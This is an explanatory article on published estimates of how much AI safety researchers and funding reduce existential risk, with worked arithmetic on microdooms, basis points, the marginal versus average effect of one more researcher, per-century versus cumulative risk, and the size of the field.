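# Published estimates of AI risk reduction per dollar, per researcher and per basis point

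## The units, and the parts every estimate has

Some donors, grantmakers and students want to lower the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future. They must choose between projects without the kind of evidence a medical charity can collect, because nobody can observe how the century would have gone without a given project. Since about 2021, several of them have still published estimates of how much one more researcher or one more million dollars lowers the probability of such a catastrophe, and of how much a funder should pay for a given reduction. Most of these estimates concern AI safety, the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Most appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

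These estimates were made to inform practical decisions. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) works out funding thresholds for SoGive, a charity evaluator that needed a way to accept or reject grants. Jordan Taylor wrote *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022) to find out how far his views on AI would have to change before a career in the field stopped looking worthwhile. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model for choosing between causes, which compares projects to prevent extinction with projects in global health.

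Two of the published numbers seem hard to reconcile. One model estimates that one more AI safety career has an effect of 49 microdooms, or 49 chances in a million of averting catastrophe. NunoSempere records that Linch, a forum member, would pay about $100 million to $1 billion for a single basis point, which is one chance in ten thousand. Forty-nine microdooms are about half a basis point, so at Linch's prices the career is worth between $49 million and $490 million, while 40 years of it at $150,000 a year would cost $6 million.

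The two figures don't contradict each other, because 49 microdooms is an effect, the amount by which the probability falls when somebody joins the field, and $100 million to $1 billion is a price, the most a funder would pay for a fall of a given size. A donor who believed both numbers would conclude that hiring researchers is a bargain.

### Existential risk, basis points and microdooms

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. His *Existential risks* sorts risks partly by how bad the outcome is. The worst grade, "terminal", includes death, but for one person it could also mean permanent brain injury or a lifetime in prison. Existential risks are those that are terminal for the whole world. Bostrom's definition, quoted in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Thomas Moynihan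 on the History of Existential Risk*, therefore covers both the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth and a drastic, permanent cut in what that life could become.

Writers differ on which events count as existential catastrophes, and Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that they have no uniform terminology. The forum question that Linch was answering counts a catastrophe as existential if it permanently leaves Earth-originating life with less than 50% of the value it could otherwise have achieved. NunoSempere considers only extinction, for simplicity, and adds that many of the same points apply to outcomes such as a stable totalitarian dictatorship. The choice of definition changes the estimates, because counting permanent dictatorship as well as extinction increases the total risk, and some projects would reduce only one of the two.

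A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage points of probability. A programme that lowers the risk from 20% to 19.99% reduces it by one basis point. A microdoom is a hundredth of a basis point, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so reducing a 20% risk by one microdoom would bring it to 19.9999%. Both units measure absolute reductions in probability. Microdooms are more convenient than basis points for single people and small grants, whose effects are smaller than those of whole programmes.

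Neither unit depends on how much a surviving humanity would be worth, which is a large part of their appeal. SoGive's *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* gives estimates of the number of beings we would lose through extinction that range from 8 × 10^9 to 5 × 10^55. Two donors at opposite ends of that range will disagree about what a project is worth, but they can still agree that it averts more microdooms than another.

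### What a basis point costs and what it is worth paying

The cost of a basis point is the amount it takes to buy one through some programme. Willingness to pay is the most a funder would or should spend on one. The word "should" is also ambiguous, and NunoSempere suspects that this ambiguity has caused a good deal of confusion and inflated the value people put on projects aimed at the far future.

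He separates three questions that can each be answered in dollars per basis point. The first is what the lives at stake are worth to the people living them, at perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 or more per year of life. The second is how much to spend before the money would do more good in global health, where about $5,000 saves a life. The third is what the best available projects against existential risk cost per basis point, with that cost as the most one would pay.

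He illustrates this with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would pay $6,000 if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. By the same reasoning, a funder deciding between two projects to reduce existential risk should care about the going rate for risk reduction, however enormous its value. The comparison with global health is for a separate decision, whether to fund existential risk reduction at all.

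### Four factors

Behind an estimate of effect there is nearly always the same product, though authors often merge two of its terms or leave one out:

**risk averted = risk at stake × share of it the field can remove × one person's (or one dollar's) share of that × the chance it would not have happened anyway**

The ancestor of this formula is a framework from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra person or dollar into scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes the three out as fractions:

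- scale is good done per percent of the problem solved;
- solvability is percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources;
- neglectedness is percent increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

When scale, solvability and neglectedness are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. For existential risk, scale is the probability at stake, solvability is the share of that probability the field can remove, and neglectedness is one person's share of the field. The fourth factor, whether somebody else would have done the work, is an addition to these three.

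The fullest worked example is *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year student at Penn who was deciding between working on AI safety and making money to give away. These are its default inputs, multiplied step by step.

| Factor | Input | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at stake | 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe | 7,500 microdooms |
| Share the field can remove | 5% of the risk per doubling of cumulative research | 375 microdooms per doubling |
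| One person's share | 1.7 researcher-years added to about 15,000, or 0.016% of a doubling | 0.061 microdooms |
| Chance it would not have happened anyway | 30% | 0.018 microdooms |

In the third row, adding 1.7 years to 15,000 raises the total by 0.011%. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so work early in a doubling contributes more than work late in it, and a small addition is worth 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times its fraction of the total. The 1.7 years is an adjusted figure. The student expected only about 3.6 working years before human-level AI made the career moot, and counted a beginner's output at 30% of the field's average.

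So this career averts about a fiftieth of a microdoom, some 2,700 times less than the 49 in the other model. A wrong input explains part of the gap. The student had credited the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% multiplies the result by 33, to about 0.6 microdooms. Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion, and the rest of the calculation offers no way to detect it.

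Surveys and forecasting tournaments estimate the risk at stake, although they disagree widely. There is close to no evidence for the share of that risk the field can remove. The Penn student, who is least confident in this parameter, took it from a forum comment proposing 5–10% per doubling. NunoSempere instead guesses the whole effect of the AI safety community so far, at 0.01% to 2%, a 200-fold range. He reasons that the effect is not completely insignificant but is definitely below 5%. He prefers guessing at this level because the figure for the whole community is large enough to have intuitions about, while the figure for one researcher is "pretty small and difficult to conceptualize". The larger figure does seem easier to have intuitions about, but that doesn't make the guess any better informed.

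The share could also be negative. One commenter on the Penn post objected that safety research may make AI easier to sell and so speed up its development, and NunoSempere raises the possibility that warnings about powerful AI attract people who want the power. The student replied by weighting the two cases. If there is a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, the expected cut is 8%, a fifth less than if harm were impossible. The worry becomes serious only if the chance of harm is near one half or the harm would be much larger than the benefit.

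One person's share is the easiest factor to count, but NunoSempere still allows anything from 300 to 10,000 people in the field, since some research helps safety without being called safety research. The chance that the work would not have happened anyway is a judgement call, and a model that leaves it out in effect sets it to 100%. The Penn student chose 30% and doubted that anyone could ever measure it. The only evidence offered came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Applications to it were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing research grew only 1.25-fold. That could mean that able replacements are waiting for every post, or that the field lacks the posts, mentors and organisations to absorb them. Taylor thought replacement was less of a worry in AI safety than in most fields because there was so much room to grow.

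### From researchers to dollars

Suppose a year of a researcher's work costs C dollars and averts m microdooms. Then one microdoom costs C/m. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so

**dollars per basis point = 100 × cost of a researcher-year ÷ microdooms averted per researcher-year**

If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, each basis point of risk reduction costs $15 million if they avert one microdoom a year, or $150 million if they avert a tenth of one. The $150,000 is the top of NunoSempere's range of $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and SoGive's editors suspected that the true cost could be higher. The cost per basis point is proportional to the researcher's annual cost, so at $70,000 a year the $15 million figure falls to $7 million.

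The formula uses years, but many estimates are per career, so converting them requires an assumption about how long a career lasts. Spread over forty years, 49 microdooms is 1.2 a year, or $12 million per basis point. Over seven years, the upper end of NunoSempere's range for the average safety career so far, it is 7 a year, or about $2 million per basis point. The Penn example, over its 3.6 years, comes to roughly $2.9 billion per basis point with the mistaken risk figure and $88 million with the corrected one.

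Some estimates invert the ratio and give basis points per million or per billion dollars. The two forms are interchangeable for a single number, but when the estimate is a distribution, the mean of one form is generally not the reciprocal of the mean of the other. In NunoSempere's benchmark for technical AI safety research, the medians are reciprocals, at $26.7 million per basis point and 0.0374 basis points per million dollars. The mean cost, however, is about $94 billion per basis point, while the mean effect is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which would imply a cost of $7.4 million per basis point. The two means disagree because in a small set of cases the field achieves almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point extremely large but barely changes the average effect. A funder with a fixed sum to spend wants to know the expected fall in risk, so the mean effect per dollar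 is the one to use, and a mean cost per basis point is best ignored.

### From basis points to lives

With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and averting one basis point of risk saves 800,000. Averting a microdoom removes a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, so nobody can identify 8,000 people who survived because of it.

| Microdooms averted per researcher-year | Researcher-years per basis point | Cost per basis point at $150,000 a year | Cost per expected present life |
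|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | $1.5 billion | $1,875 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | $150 million | $188 |
| 1 | 100 | $15 million | $19 |
| 10 | 10 | $1.5 million | $1.90 |

Converting a basis point of existential risk to 800,000 deaths is valid only if the catastrophe kills everyone. A permanent dictatorship may be an existential catastrophe but leave most people alive. The conversion also leaves out people not yet born. The Penn student counts future generations, discounted for the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity first, and estimates that about 90 billion people are at stake, which makes a microdoom worth 90,000 lives.

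The conversion also gives the cost per basis point at which reducing extinction risk is as cost-effective as global health work, for a donor who cares only about people now living. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $4,000 a life, saving 800,000 lives costs $3.2 billion. SoGive did the same calculation with its own standard of £5,000 a life and got £4 billion.

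## Absolute or relative, marginal or average, this century or for all time

A charity's claim that its programme "cuts AI risk by 1%" can mean several things. With a starting risk of 20%, the cut is 100 basis points if the 1% is absolute and 20 if it is relative. If the charity divided a whole field's achievement by the number of people in the field, the figure is an average, and the next donation may buy several times less than it suggests. The period matters too, because a cut in this century's risk may be worth a thousandth as much as an equal cut in the chance that humanity ever dies out.

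### Relative and absolute cuts

A relative cut removes a fraction of the risk, while an absolute cut subtracts a fixed amount from the probability. A 1% relative cut lowers a 20% risk to 19.8%, and a 1% absolute cut, meaning one percentage point, lowers it to 19%. The absolute cut is larger by a factor of one over the starting risk, which is five in this example.

| Starting risk | After a 1% relative cut | After a one-point absolute cut | Ratio of the two cuts |
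|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% (50 bp) | 49% (100 bp) | 2 |
| 20% | 19.8% (20 bp) | 19% (100 bp) | 5 |
| 5% | 4.95% (5 bp) | 4% (100 bp) | 20 |
| 1% | 0.99% (1 bp) | 0% (100 bp) | 100 |

The ambiguity therefore matters more the lower the starting risk is. Suppose the programme cost $1 billion. If the starting risk was 20%, it paid $10 million per basis point on the absolute reading and $50 million on the relative one. If the starting risk was 1%, the figures are $10 million and $1 billion, and the absolute reading would mean that the programme had eliminated the risk.

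Some authors state whether they mean a relative or an absolute reduction. A forum post that prices risk reduction for the US government, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament, specifies a cut of 1%, "not one percentage point". The clarification was necessary because the tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier questions) put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is too low to fall by a full percentage point.

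Other claims are unclear about which kind of reduction they mean. When SoGive collected forum members' answers about what a 0.01% reduction is worth, it concluded that most of them seemed to mean an absolute cut this century, but that this was unclear. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), a defence of spending on existential risk, discusses "getting the odds of going extinct this century down 1%" without specifying absolute or relative, although its other sums multiply the cut by the number of future people and so treat it as absolute. A technical report on the value of preventing extinction called a relative cut of 0.01% "one basis point" until a reader objected and its author agreed to reword it. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic, also made a mistake in his 2022 forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where he called one fall in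 risk "a reduction of 200,000%". No risk can fall by more than 100% of itself, and his number matches the ratio between a 20% risk and a 0.01% one.

Anyone who uses a relative figure has to supply a starting risk. The Penn student's 5% per doubling was relative, so correcting the starting risk changed the result a lot. If the student had assumed a fixed number of basis points per doubling, the correction would not have affected it. It isn't obvious which assumption is better. The relative version implies that the same work achieves more when the danger is greater, and Thorstad grants in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*, that halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% one.

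The reader also needs to know which risk the percentage refers to. If AI accounts for 5 percentage points of a 20% total existential risk, a 1% relative cut in AI risk is 5 basis points, and a 1% relative cut in all existential risk is 20 basis points.

### The next researcher and the average one

A donor deciding whether to give another million dollars, or a student deciding whether to join the field, needs to know the marginal effect. Many published figures are averages, because the easiest way to get a number per person is to guess what the whole field achieves and divide by the number of people in it. The average equals the marginal effect only if every researcher adds as much as the one before.

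Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount. For example, the risk might be 20% with one researcher and fall by 10 basis points, or 1,000 microdooms, with each doubling.

| Researchers | Total effect (microdooms) | Average per researcher | Effect of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,000 | 250 | 87 |
| 128 | 7,000 | 55 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 9.8 | 1.4 |

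With 1,024 people, the average overstates the effect of the next person about sevenfold. For a large field, the overstatement is close to the natural logarithm of the factor by which the field has grown, so it is about 2.3 after tenfold growth and 4.6 after hundredfold growth. The average is a tolerable shortcut for a tiny field but becomes a poor one as the field grows.

In a 2022 estimate of the value of a safety career, Jordan Taylor assumed a 10% chance that the community of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would avert disaster in the scenarios where their work matters. He then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, and proposed a 5–10% relative cut in risk per doubling instead.

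This commenter expected the results to be "pretty similar but a bit smaller" than Taylor's, which the arithmetic supports. With N people in the field, one more adds about 1.44/N of a doubling. At 5–10% per doubling, that gives 7%/N to 14%/N, compared with Taylor's 10%/N. The difference is small because the commenter's figure implies that the whole field achieves much more than 10%, which nearly offsets the diminishing returns. If Taylor had spread his 10% total over seven doublings, the next person's share would have fallen to about 2%/N.

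Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to his spreadsheet. It assumes that contributions decay exponentially with each person added, at a rate based on an estimate of how much worse the field would do at half its size. That is easier to think about than the slope of a curve, but it greatly affects the result. If half the field would achieve 60% of the total, the next person adds about 65% of the average person's contribution. If half would achieve 75%, the next person adds 27%, and if half would achieve 90%, only 5%.

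Another commenter thought the whole objection nitpicky because nobody can say exactly how talent turns into results. Each added person could even contribute more than the last. A brilliant researcher might not solve AI safety alone, but an entire organisation like Anthropic might, and then the people who complete it would add more than the average. This is a good reason not to trust any particular curve relating headcount to results, but not a reason to assume a straight line, as dividing by headcount does.

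An average is the right number for judging a field as a whole, for instance whether the money spent on it so far was worth spending. Dividing NunoSempere's guess at what the AI safety community has achieved by the community's size gives an average of this kind. An average is also right if returns are constant. A funder large enough to change the size of the field needs the average over the people it would add. In the example, doubling the field from 1,024 adds 1,000 microdooms, or 0.98 per new person, which is less than the first newcomer's 1.4 and a tenth of the existing average.

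### A small cut over a very long future

A probability of extinction also needs a time span. Thorstad separates period risk, the chance of a catastrophe within one span such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance that one happens at least once over many spans. If every century carries the same risk r, then

**cumulative risk over N centuries = 1 − (1 − r)^N**

At 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about two chances in ten billion of lasting a hundred.

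Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, used this distinction to criticize a calculation by Bostrom. *Ethics* published a version of the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom imagines that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years at a population of one billion, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He infers that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth at least a hundred million lives.

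The multiplication is correct, and Bostrom's wording makes clear that the cut is absolute. But it works only for a cut in cumulative risk, because only that adds a 10^-8 chance of getting the whole billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, the risk per century must satisfy

**(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^-8**

The solution is a risk of at most about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6, which doesn't affect the argument). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, around 100,000 times higher. A cut that sounds negligible therefore requires, at best, removing almost all of the risk in every century to come.

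Thorstad adds that people alive today have little control over risks a million centuries away and would depend on an enormous number of later generations to keep those risks low. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

People today can plausibly change only the risk in their own century. To value a reduction in that risk, Thorstad uses a model he credits to Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Each century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk r. Surviving this century is then worth v for the century itself, plus a 1 − r chance of another v for the next, and so on, which adds up to v/r. At a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life,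 however long the Earth stays habitable.

An absolute cut of f in this century's risk is therefore worth fv/r. A relative cut of f reduces the probability by only fr, so it is worth fv. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. A basis point is an absolute cut, so it is worth a hundred times as much if the risk is 0.2% a century as if it is 20%. A higher risk makes each basis point less valuable, even though people usually offer it as a reason to spend more on prevention. This is because humanity, if it survives this century, is more likely to die out in a later one.

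Making the cut permanent helps surprisingly little. At a 20% risk, a 10% relative cut is worth a tenth of v if it lasts only this century and five-ninths of v if it applies to every future century too. Assuming that later centuries are better than this one raises the value more, but mainly when the risk is low. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% relative cut this century is worth 4.5v at a 20% risk and about 5 million v at a 0.02% risk.

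Thorstad shows how much these choices matter by reworking a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, using assumptions that all fit the phrase "a 1% reduction". Their $250 billion programme cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms, and they assume a future of ten billion people for a million years. At the highest risk they consider, a 2% chance of catastrophe per century, the programme saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. Thorstad keeps those inputs but adds other dangers, so that the total risk is 20% a century. If the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If it does so only in this century, the cost is $250, which is two thousand times the original and more than the roughly $100 he estimates for the best global health work.

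### SoGive's conversion to risk per century

SoGive ran into the same problem when it tried to set a price per basis point, and borrowed Thorstad's method. Its smaller scenario gives humanity at most another 800,000 years, or 8,000 centuries, containing 10^14 beings. For a one-in-ten-thousand chance of lasting that long,

**(1 − r)^8,000 = 0.0001, so r ≈ 0.00115**

SoGive rounds this to 11 in 10,000. One basis point of cumulative survival therefore requires the risk per century to fall from Ord's one in six to about 0.11%, a drop of 1,656 basis points. For a future of 100 billion years, the required risk is about 92 in ten billion, roughly 120,000 times lower, yet the drop is 1,667 basis points, only 11 more. Absolute cuts are a poor measure of progress towards very low risks, because nearly all of the basis points come from the initial fall from one in six to about 0.11%.

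SoGive then calculated that one basis point of cumulative survival saves 10^10 of the 10^14 beings in expectation, which is worth £50 trillion at £5,000 a life. It divided this by 1,656 to get £30 billion per basis point of risk per century.

The division wrongly assumes that each of the 1,656 basis points contributes equally. At a constant one-in-six risk, the chance of surviving 8,000 centuries is about 10^-633, and as the risk falls, that chance stays negligible until the last few basis points. The calculation also requires the lower risk to hold for all 8,000 centuries, so it doesn't give the value of cutting the risk in this century alone. In Thorstad's simple model, which does, surviving this century at a one-in-six risk is worth six centuries of 12.5 billion beings each. A basis point is then worth 7.5 million lives, or £37.5 billion.

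The two answers are close by coincidence. In SoGive's method, the price grows in proportion to the number of centuries available, but under constant risk humanity almost never reaches the later ones. For SoGive's larger scenario, with 5 × 10^55 beings over 100 billion years, its method gives £1.5 × 10^52 per basis point, a hundred thousand times the simple model's figure of about £1.5 × 10^47. SoGive labelled the calculation uncertain and asked readers to help improve the maths.

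### If the danger is temporary

This changes if the time of perils hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and risk will drop to a low level if humanity survives it. A cut in this century's risk then raises the chance of long-term survival by almost the same amount.

Cutting this century's risk by one basis point raises the chance of surviving the whole future by one basis point times the chance of surviving everything after this century. The two gains are therefore equal if the danger ends with this century, and the gain over the whole future shrinks as later risk grows.

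| Risk per century afterwards | Basis points of survival over 800,000 years | Basis points of survival over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | effectively 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A two-thousandfold fall in risk per century, from 20% to one in 10,000, would be enough for SoGive's shorter future but useless for Bostrom's longer one. The danger also has to end soon, because each further century at 20% multiplies the entries in the table by 0.8. A perilous period of five centuries reduces them to 41% of their original values, and one of twenty centuries reduces them to 1.4%. Two people could agree on how much a project lowers risk this century and still report cumulative figures 70 times apart, because one expects the danger to end in 2100 and the other expects it to last two thousand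 years.

Ord defended Bostrom in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agreed that lasting a billion years requires a risk of roughly one in a billion per year, but noted that some lineages have managed something comparable, such as the nautilus family, which has survived for 500 million years. He argued that Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity's risk falls that far. The project being evaluated only has to get humanity through the present danger, because something else could lower the risk later.

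His last point answers part of Thorstad's complaint, since a donor who averts a catastrophe this century need not also control the next million centuries. But a one-in-a-million chance reduces Bostrom's hundred million lives to a hundred. A defender could raise the figure again, because Ord's best guess at the probability is much higher and Bostrom's scenario leaves out space settlement. The higher figure would then depend on an unmeasured probability and a hypothetical future population. Ord suggested that a better criticism of such estimates would be that they draw much of their expected value from extreme, unlikely outcomes, and that we might doubt whether to choose by expected value in such cases.

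*Contra Thorstad* supposes larger chances, 10% that near-zero risk is achievable at all and 10% that nothing else kills humanity before then. Together these give a 1% chance of safety, so averting a catastrophe is worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. In SoGive's smaller scenario, a basis point off this century's risk would be worth £50 trillion with guaranteed safety, and so about £500 billion at these odds. That is still 13 times the £37.5 billion that the constant-risk model gives. With a larger future, nearly all the value comes from the 1% chance of safety.

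Commenters on Thorstad's 2022 post argued at length over whether 1% is too high or too low. One pointed out that risk must have been low for most of human history, since we are still here. If risk is high now, they argued, it could later stay high or fall back, and neither is obviously more likely, so putting less than 10% on a fall would require a positive argument. Another replied that the case for spending depends on a short period of danger followed by very low risk, which is only a fraction of the possible falls. Risk that oscillates or rises steadily with technology would give no such period. The first commenter conceded that leaving out oscillation was a large omission, but still doubted that priors alone could make the hypothesis vanishingly unlikely.

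People have proposed that the risk would fall because a civilisation spread over many planets is harder to destroy, and because richer people may spend more on not dying. Thorstad welcomed attempts to model these effects. But he noted that in Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, where safety research reduces risk exponentially, humanity survives only if the research works fast enough, and the model assumes that speed instead of deriving it. He doubted that population growth alone would reverse his conclusions.

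Much of the remaining hope rests on AI. *Contra Thorstad* holds that very advanced AI might all but eliminate the possibility of extinction for billions of years. A commenter on that post observed that the argument for preventing AI catastrophe then requires more than a dangerous technology and a large future. The same technology, if handled well, must also remove nearly every other danger. The commenter expected many people, including funders, to find this argument less attractive. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous but not that powerful has reason to doubt that this century is the last perilous one, and should value a basis point of risk reduction closer to the constant-risk figure.

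A donor who counts only people now alive can ignore the dispute over whether extinction risk will fall after a time of perils. A catastrophe this century would kill those people whatever the risk in later centuries, so cutting this century's extinction risk by one basis point is worth £4 billion by SoGive's standard either way.

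## Risk averted per additional researcher

The estimate that one more AI safety career averts 49 microdooms comes from a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose author called its three models "extremely naive and simple". The logarithmic model gives 49, the linear model gives 10, and the third, in which a few people do most of the good, gives a median of 31 and a mean of 286. All three start from a field of 350 people and measure absolute reductions in risk. Most of the gap between 49 and 286 comes from dividing nearly the same total in two different ways.

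### The logarithmic model

The author assumes that a field of some ideal size, set at 100,000 people, would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that risk falls with the logarithm of the headcount. Write A for the total reduction, I for the ideal size and N for the current size. The field has then achieved

**reduction so far = A × ln N ÷ ln I**

and the next person adds the slope of that curve:

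**A ÷ (N × ln I) = 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.51) ≈ 0.0000496**

That is 49.6 microdooms, which the post gives as 49. There are five tenfold steps between one person and 100,000, so each step, whether from 1 person to 10 or from 10,000 to 100,000, removes 4 percentage points of risk. Each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points.

The model implies that the first 350 people had already reduced risk by 0.20 × 5.86 ÷ 11.51, or 10.2 percentage points, more than half of what 100,000 people could ever remove. That is five times the top of NunoSempere's range for the whole community, 0.01% to 2%. If a curve of the same shape reached only 2 points at 350 people, the next career would avert 9.8 microdooms. If it reached 0.01 points, the next career would avert 0.05.

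Giving less credit to past work can also raise the estimate. Suppose the first 350 people had achieved nothing and all 20 points of risk reduction would come as the field grew from 350 people to 100,000. The next career would then avert about 101 microdooms. The estimate therefore depends on whether one trusts the guess about the past or the guess about the ideal field, which move the estimate in opposite directions.

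The author also warned that the models assume a risk from AI above 20%, since no field can take 20 percentage points off a smaller risk. With a starting risk of 25%, the ideal field would remove four-fifths of the danger. Someone who accepts that share but puts the risk at 5% would get a fifth of the result, or 9.9 microdooms. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the next career averts 0.75 microdooms. The post's conclusion that one more professional averts at least one microdoom on every model therefore holds only for readers who already think the risk is high.

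### The linear model

The author assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would lower risk by 10 percentage points, with every recruit contributing equally. Dividing 0.10 by 9,650 recruits gives 10.4 microdooms each, which the author rounds to 10.

The linear model gives a larger risk reduction than the logarithmic one for the expansion as a whole. Growing from 350 to 10,000 researchers averts 10.4 microdooms per recruit on the linear model and 6.0 on the logarithmic one, where the total reduction is only 5.8 percentage points. On the logarithmic model, the reduction per recruit falls from 49.6 microdooms for the first to 1.7 for the last, so the next recruit averts about five times as much risk as on the linear model. The choice of model therefore matters more to a student deciding whether to join now than to a funder planning to pay for the whole expansion.

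### The Pareto model

The third model drops the assumption that researchers are interchangeable. It uses a Pareto distribution, in which a small minority accounts for most of the total. The author assumes that the 350 people in the field are lowering risk by 10 points, and that 10% of them produce 90% of that reduction.

On those assumptions, 35 people share 9 points, or about 2,570 microdooms each, and the other 315 share one point, or about 32 each. The post gives these percentiles:

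| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| 30th percentile | 20 |
| Median | 31 |
| 70th percentile | 61 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The percentiles imply a slightly larger contribution from ordinary researchers than the stated split does. Even if each researcher only matched the percentile just below them, the bottom nine-tenths would together remove about 1.1 points, compared with 1 point under the split. The mean is 10 points divided by 350 people, so it doesn't depend on the split.

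That makes 286 an average effect, while 49 and 10 are marginal effects. The logarithmic curve gives almost the same average for the existing field, 291 microdooms per person (10.2 percentage points over 350 people), but on that curve the 351st person averts only about a sixth of the average. If that ratio holds for everyone, a newcomer of median ability averts about 5 microdooms instead of 31.

One commenter found that the percentiles never changed with the ideal size of the field. This seemed wrong, since each person ought to matter less if the problem needed 10 million people instead of 100,000. The Pareto model includes only a headcount and a current achievement, not an ideal size, so its results cannot reflect how much work remains. The logarithmic model's results do depend on the ideal size, but only weakly, because the model uses the logarithm of that size. Raising the ideal size from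 100,000 to 10 million lowers the next career's effect from 49.6 microdooms to 35.

The mean is the right expected value for somebody who has no idea where they will rank, even though more than nine in ten people will do less than the mean. Most people have some idea, though. A student with a strong research record should expect to do more than the median, and one who has struggled should expect to do less. On this distribution, the difference in talent could easily matter more than everything on which the other two models differ.

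### How many people work on AI safety

The logarithmic estimate is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so a headcount that is too low inflates it. The headcount of 350 was reasonable in 2023, when a widely used estimate was 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, but the field has grown a lot since then.

A September 2025 count of staff at each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn and research output, came to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, or 1,100 altogether. Because it covers organisations known for AI safety, it misses academics and company researchers who do similar work under another label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed at 10 people, thought the right number was about 18. The count also includes some overcounting. One research group appears twice, with 10 people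 in one row and 40 in another, and a member of a Cambridge institute listed at 25 people suggested that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant. Another reader observed that the revised count had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current technical total was probably 50–100% too low.

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count because the companies don't publish the numbers. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 count had only 105 people at those companies, so using the newer figure would raise the total to about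 1,370. But Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff working on chatbots' effects on mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none supplied a better one.

Broader estimates are higher and less precise. Qureshi (2026), in the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, including misuse and systems that pursue the wrong goals. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader he was pretty confident that the number working on the latter problem alone was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which remained unpublished.

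The number of people working on AI safety in 2026 is probably between 2,000 and 3,000. Raising the count of 1,100 by 50–100% for people it misses gives 1,650 to 2,200, and a year's growth at 25%, roughly the rate in the 2025 data, brings that to about 2,100 to 2,750. This calculation is rough, and a narrow definition of safety work would still give 1,100, while a broad one could give 5,000.

| People in the field | Risk removed so far, on the logarithmic curve | Effect of the next career |
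|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 49.6 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 15.8 microdooms |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 8.7 microdooms |
| 5,000 | 14.8 points | 3.5 microdooms |

The same formula gives about 9 microdooms with a current headcount, less than a fifth of the published figure. Using the formula means accepting that, if the field grew from 350 people to 2,000, the newcomers have already removed another 3 percentage points of existential risk (middle column).

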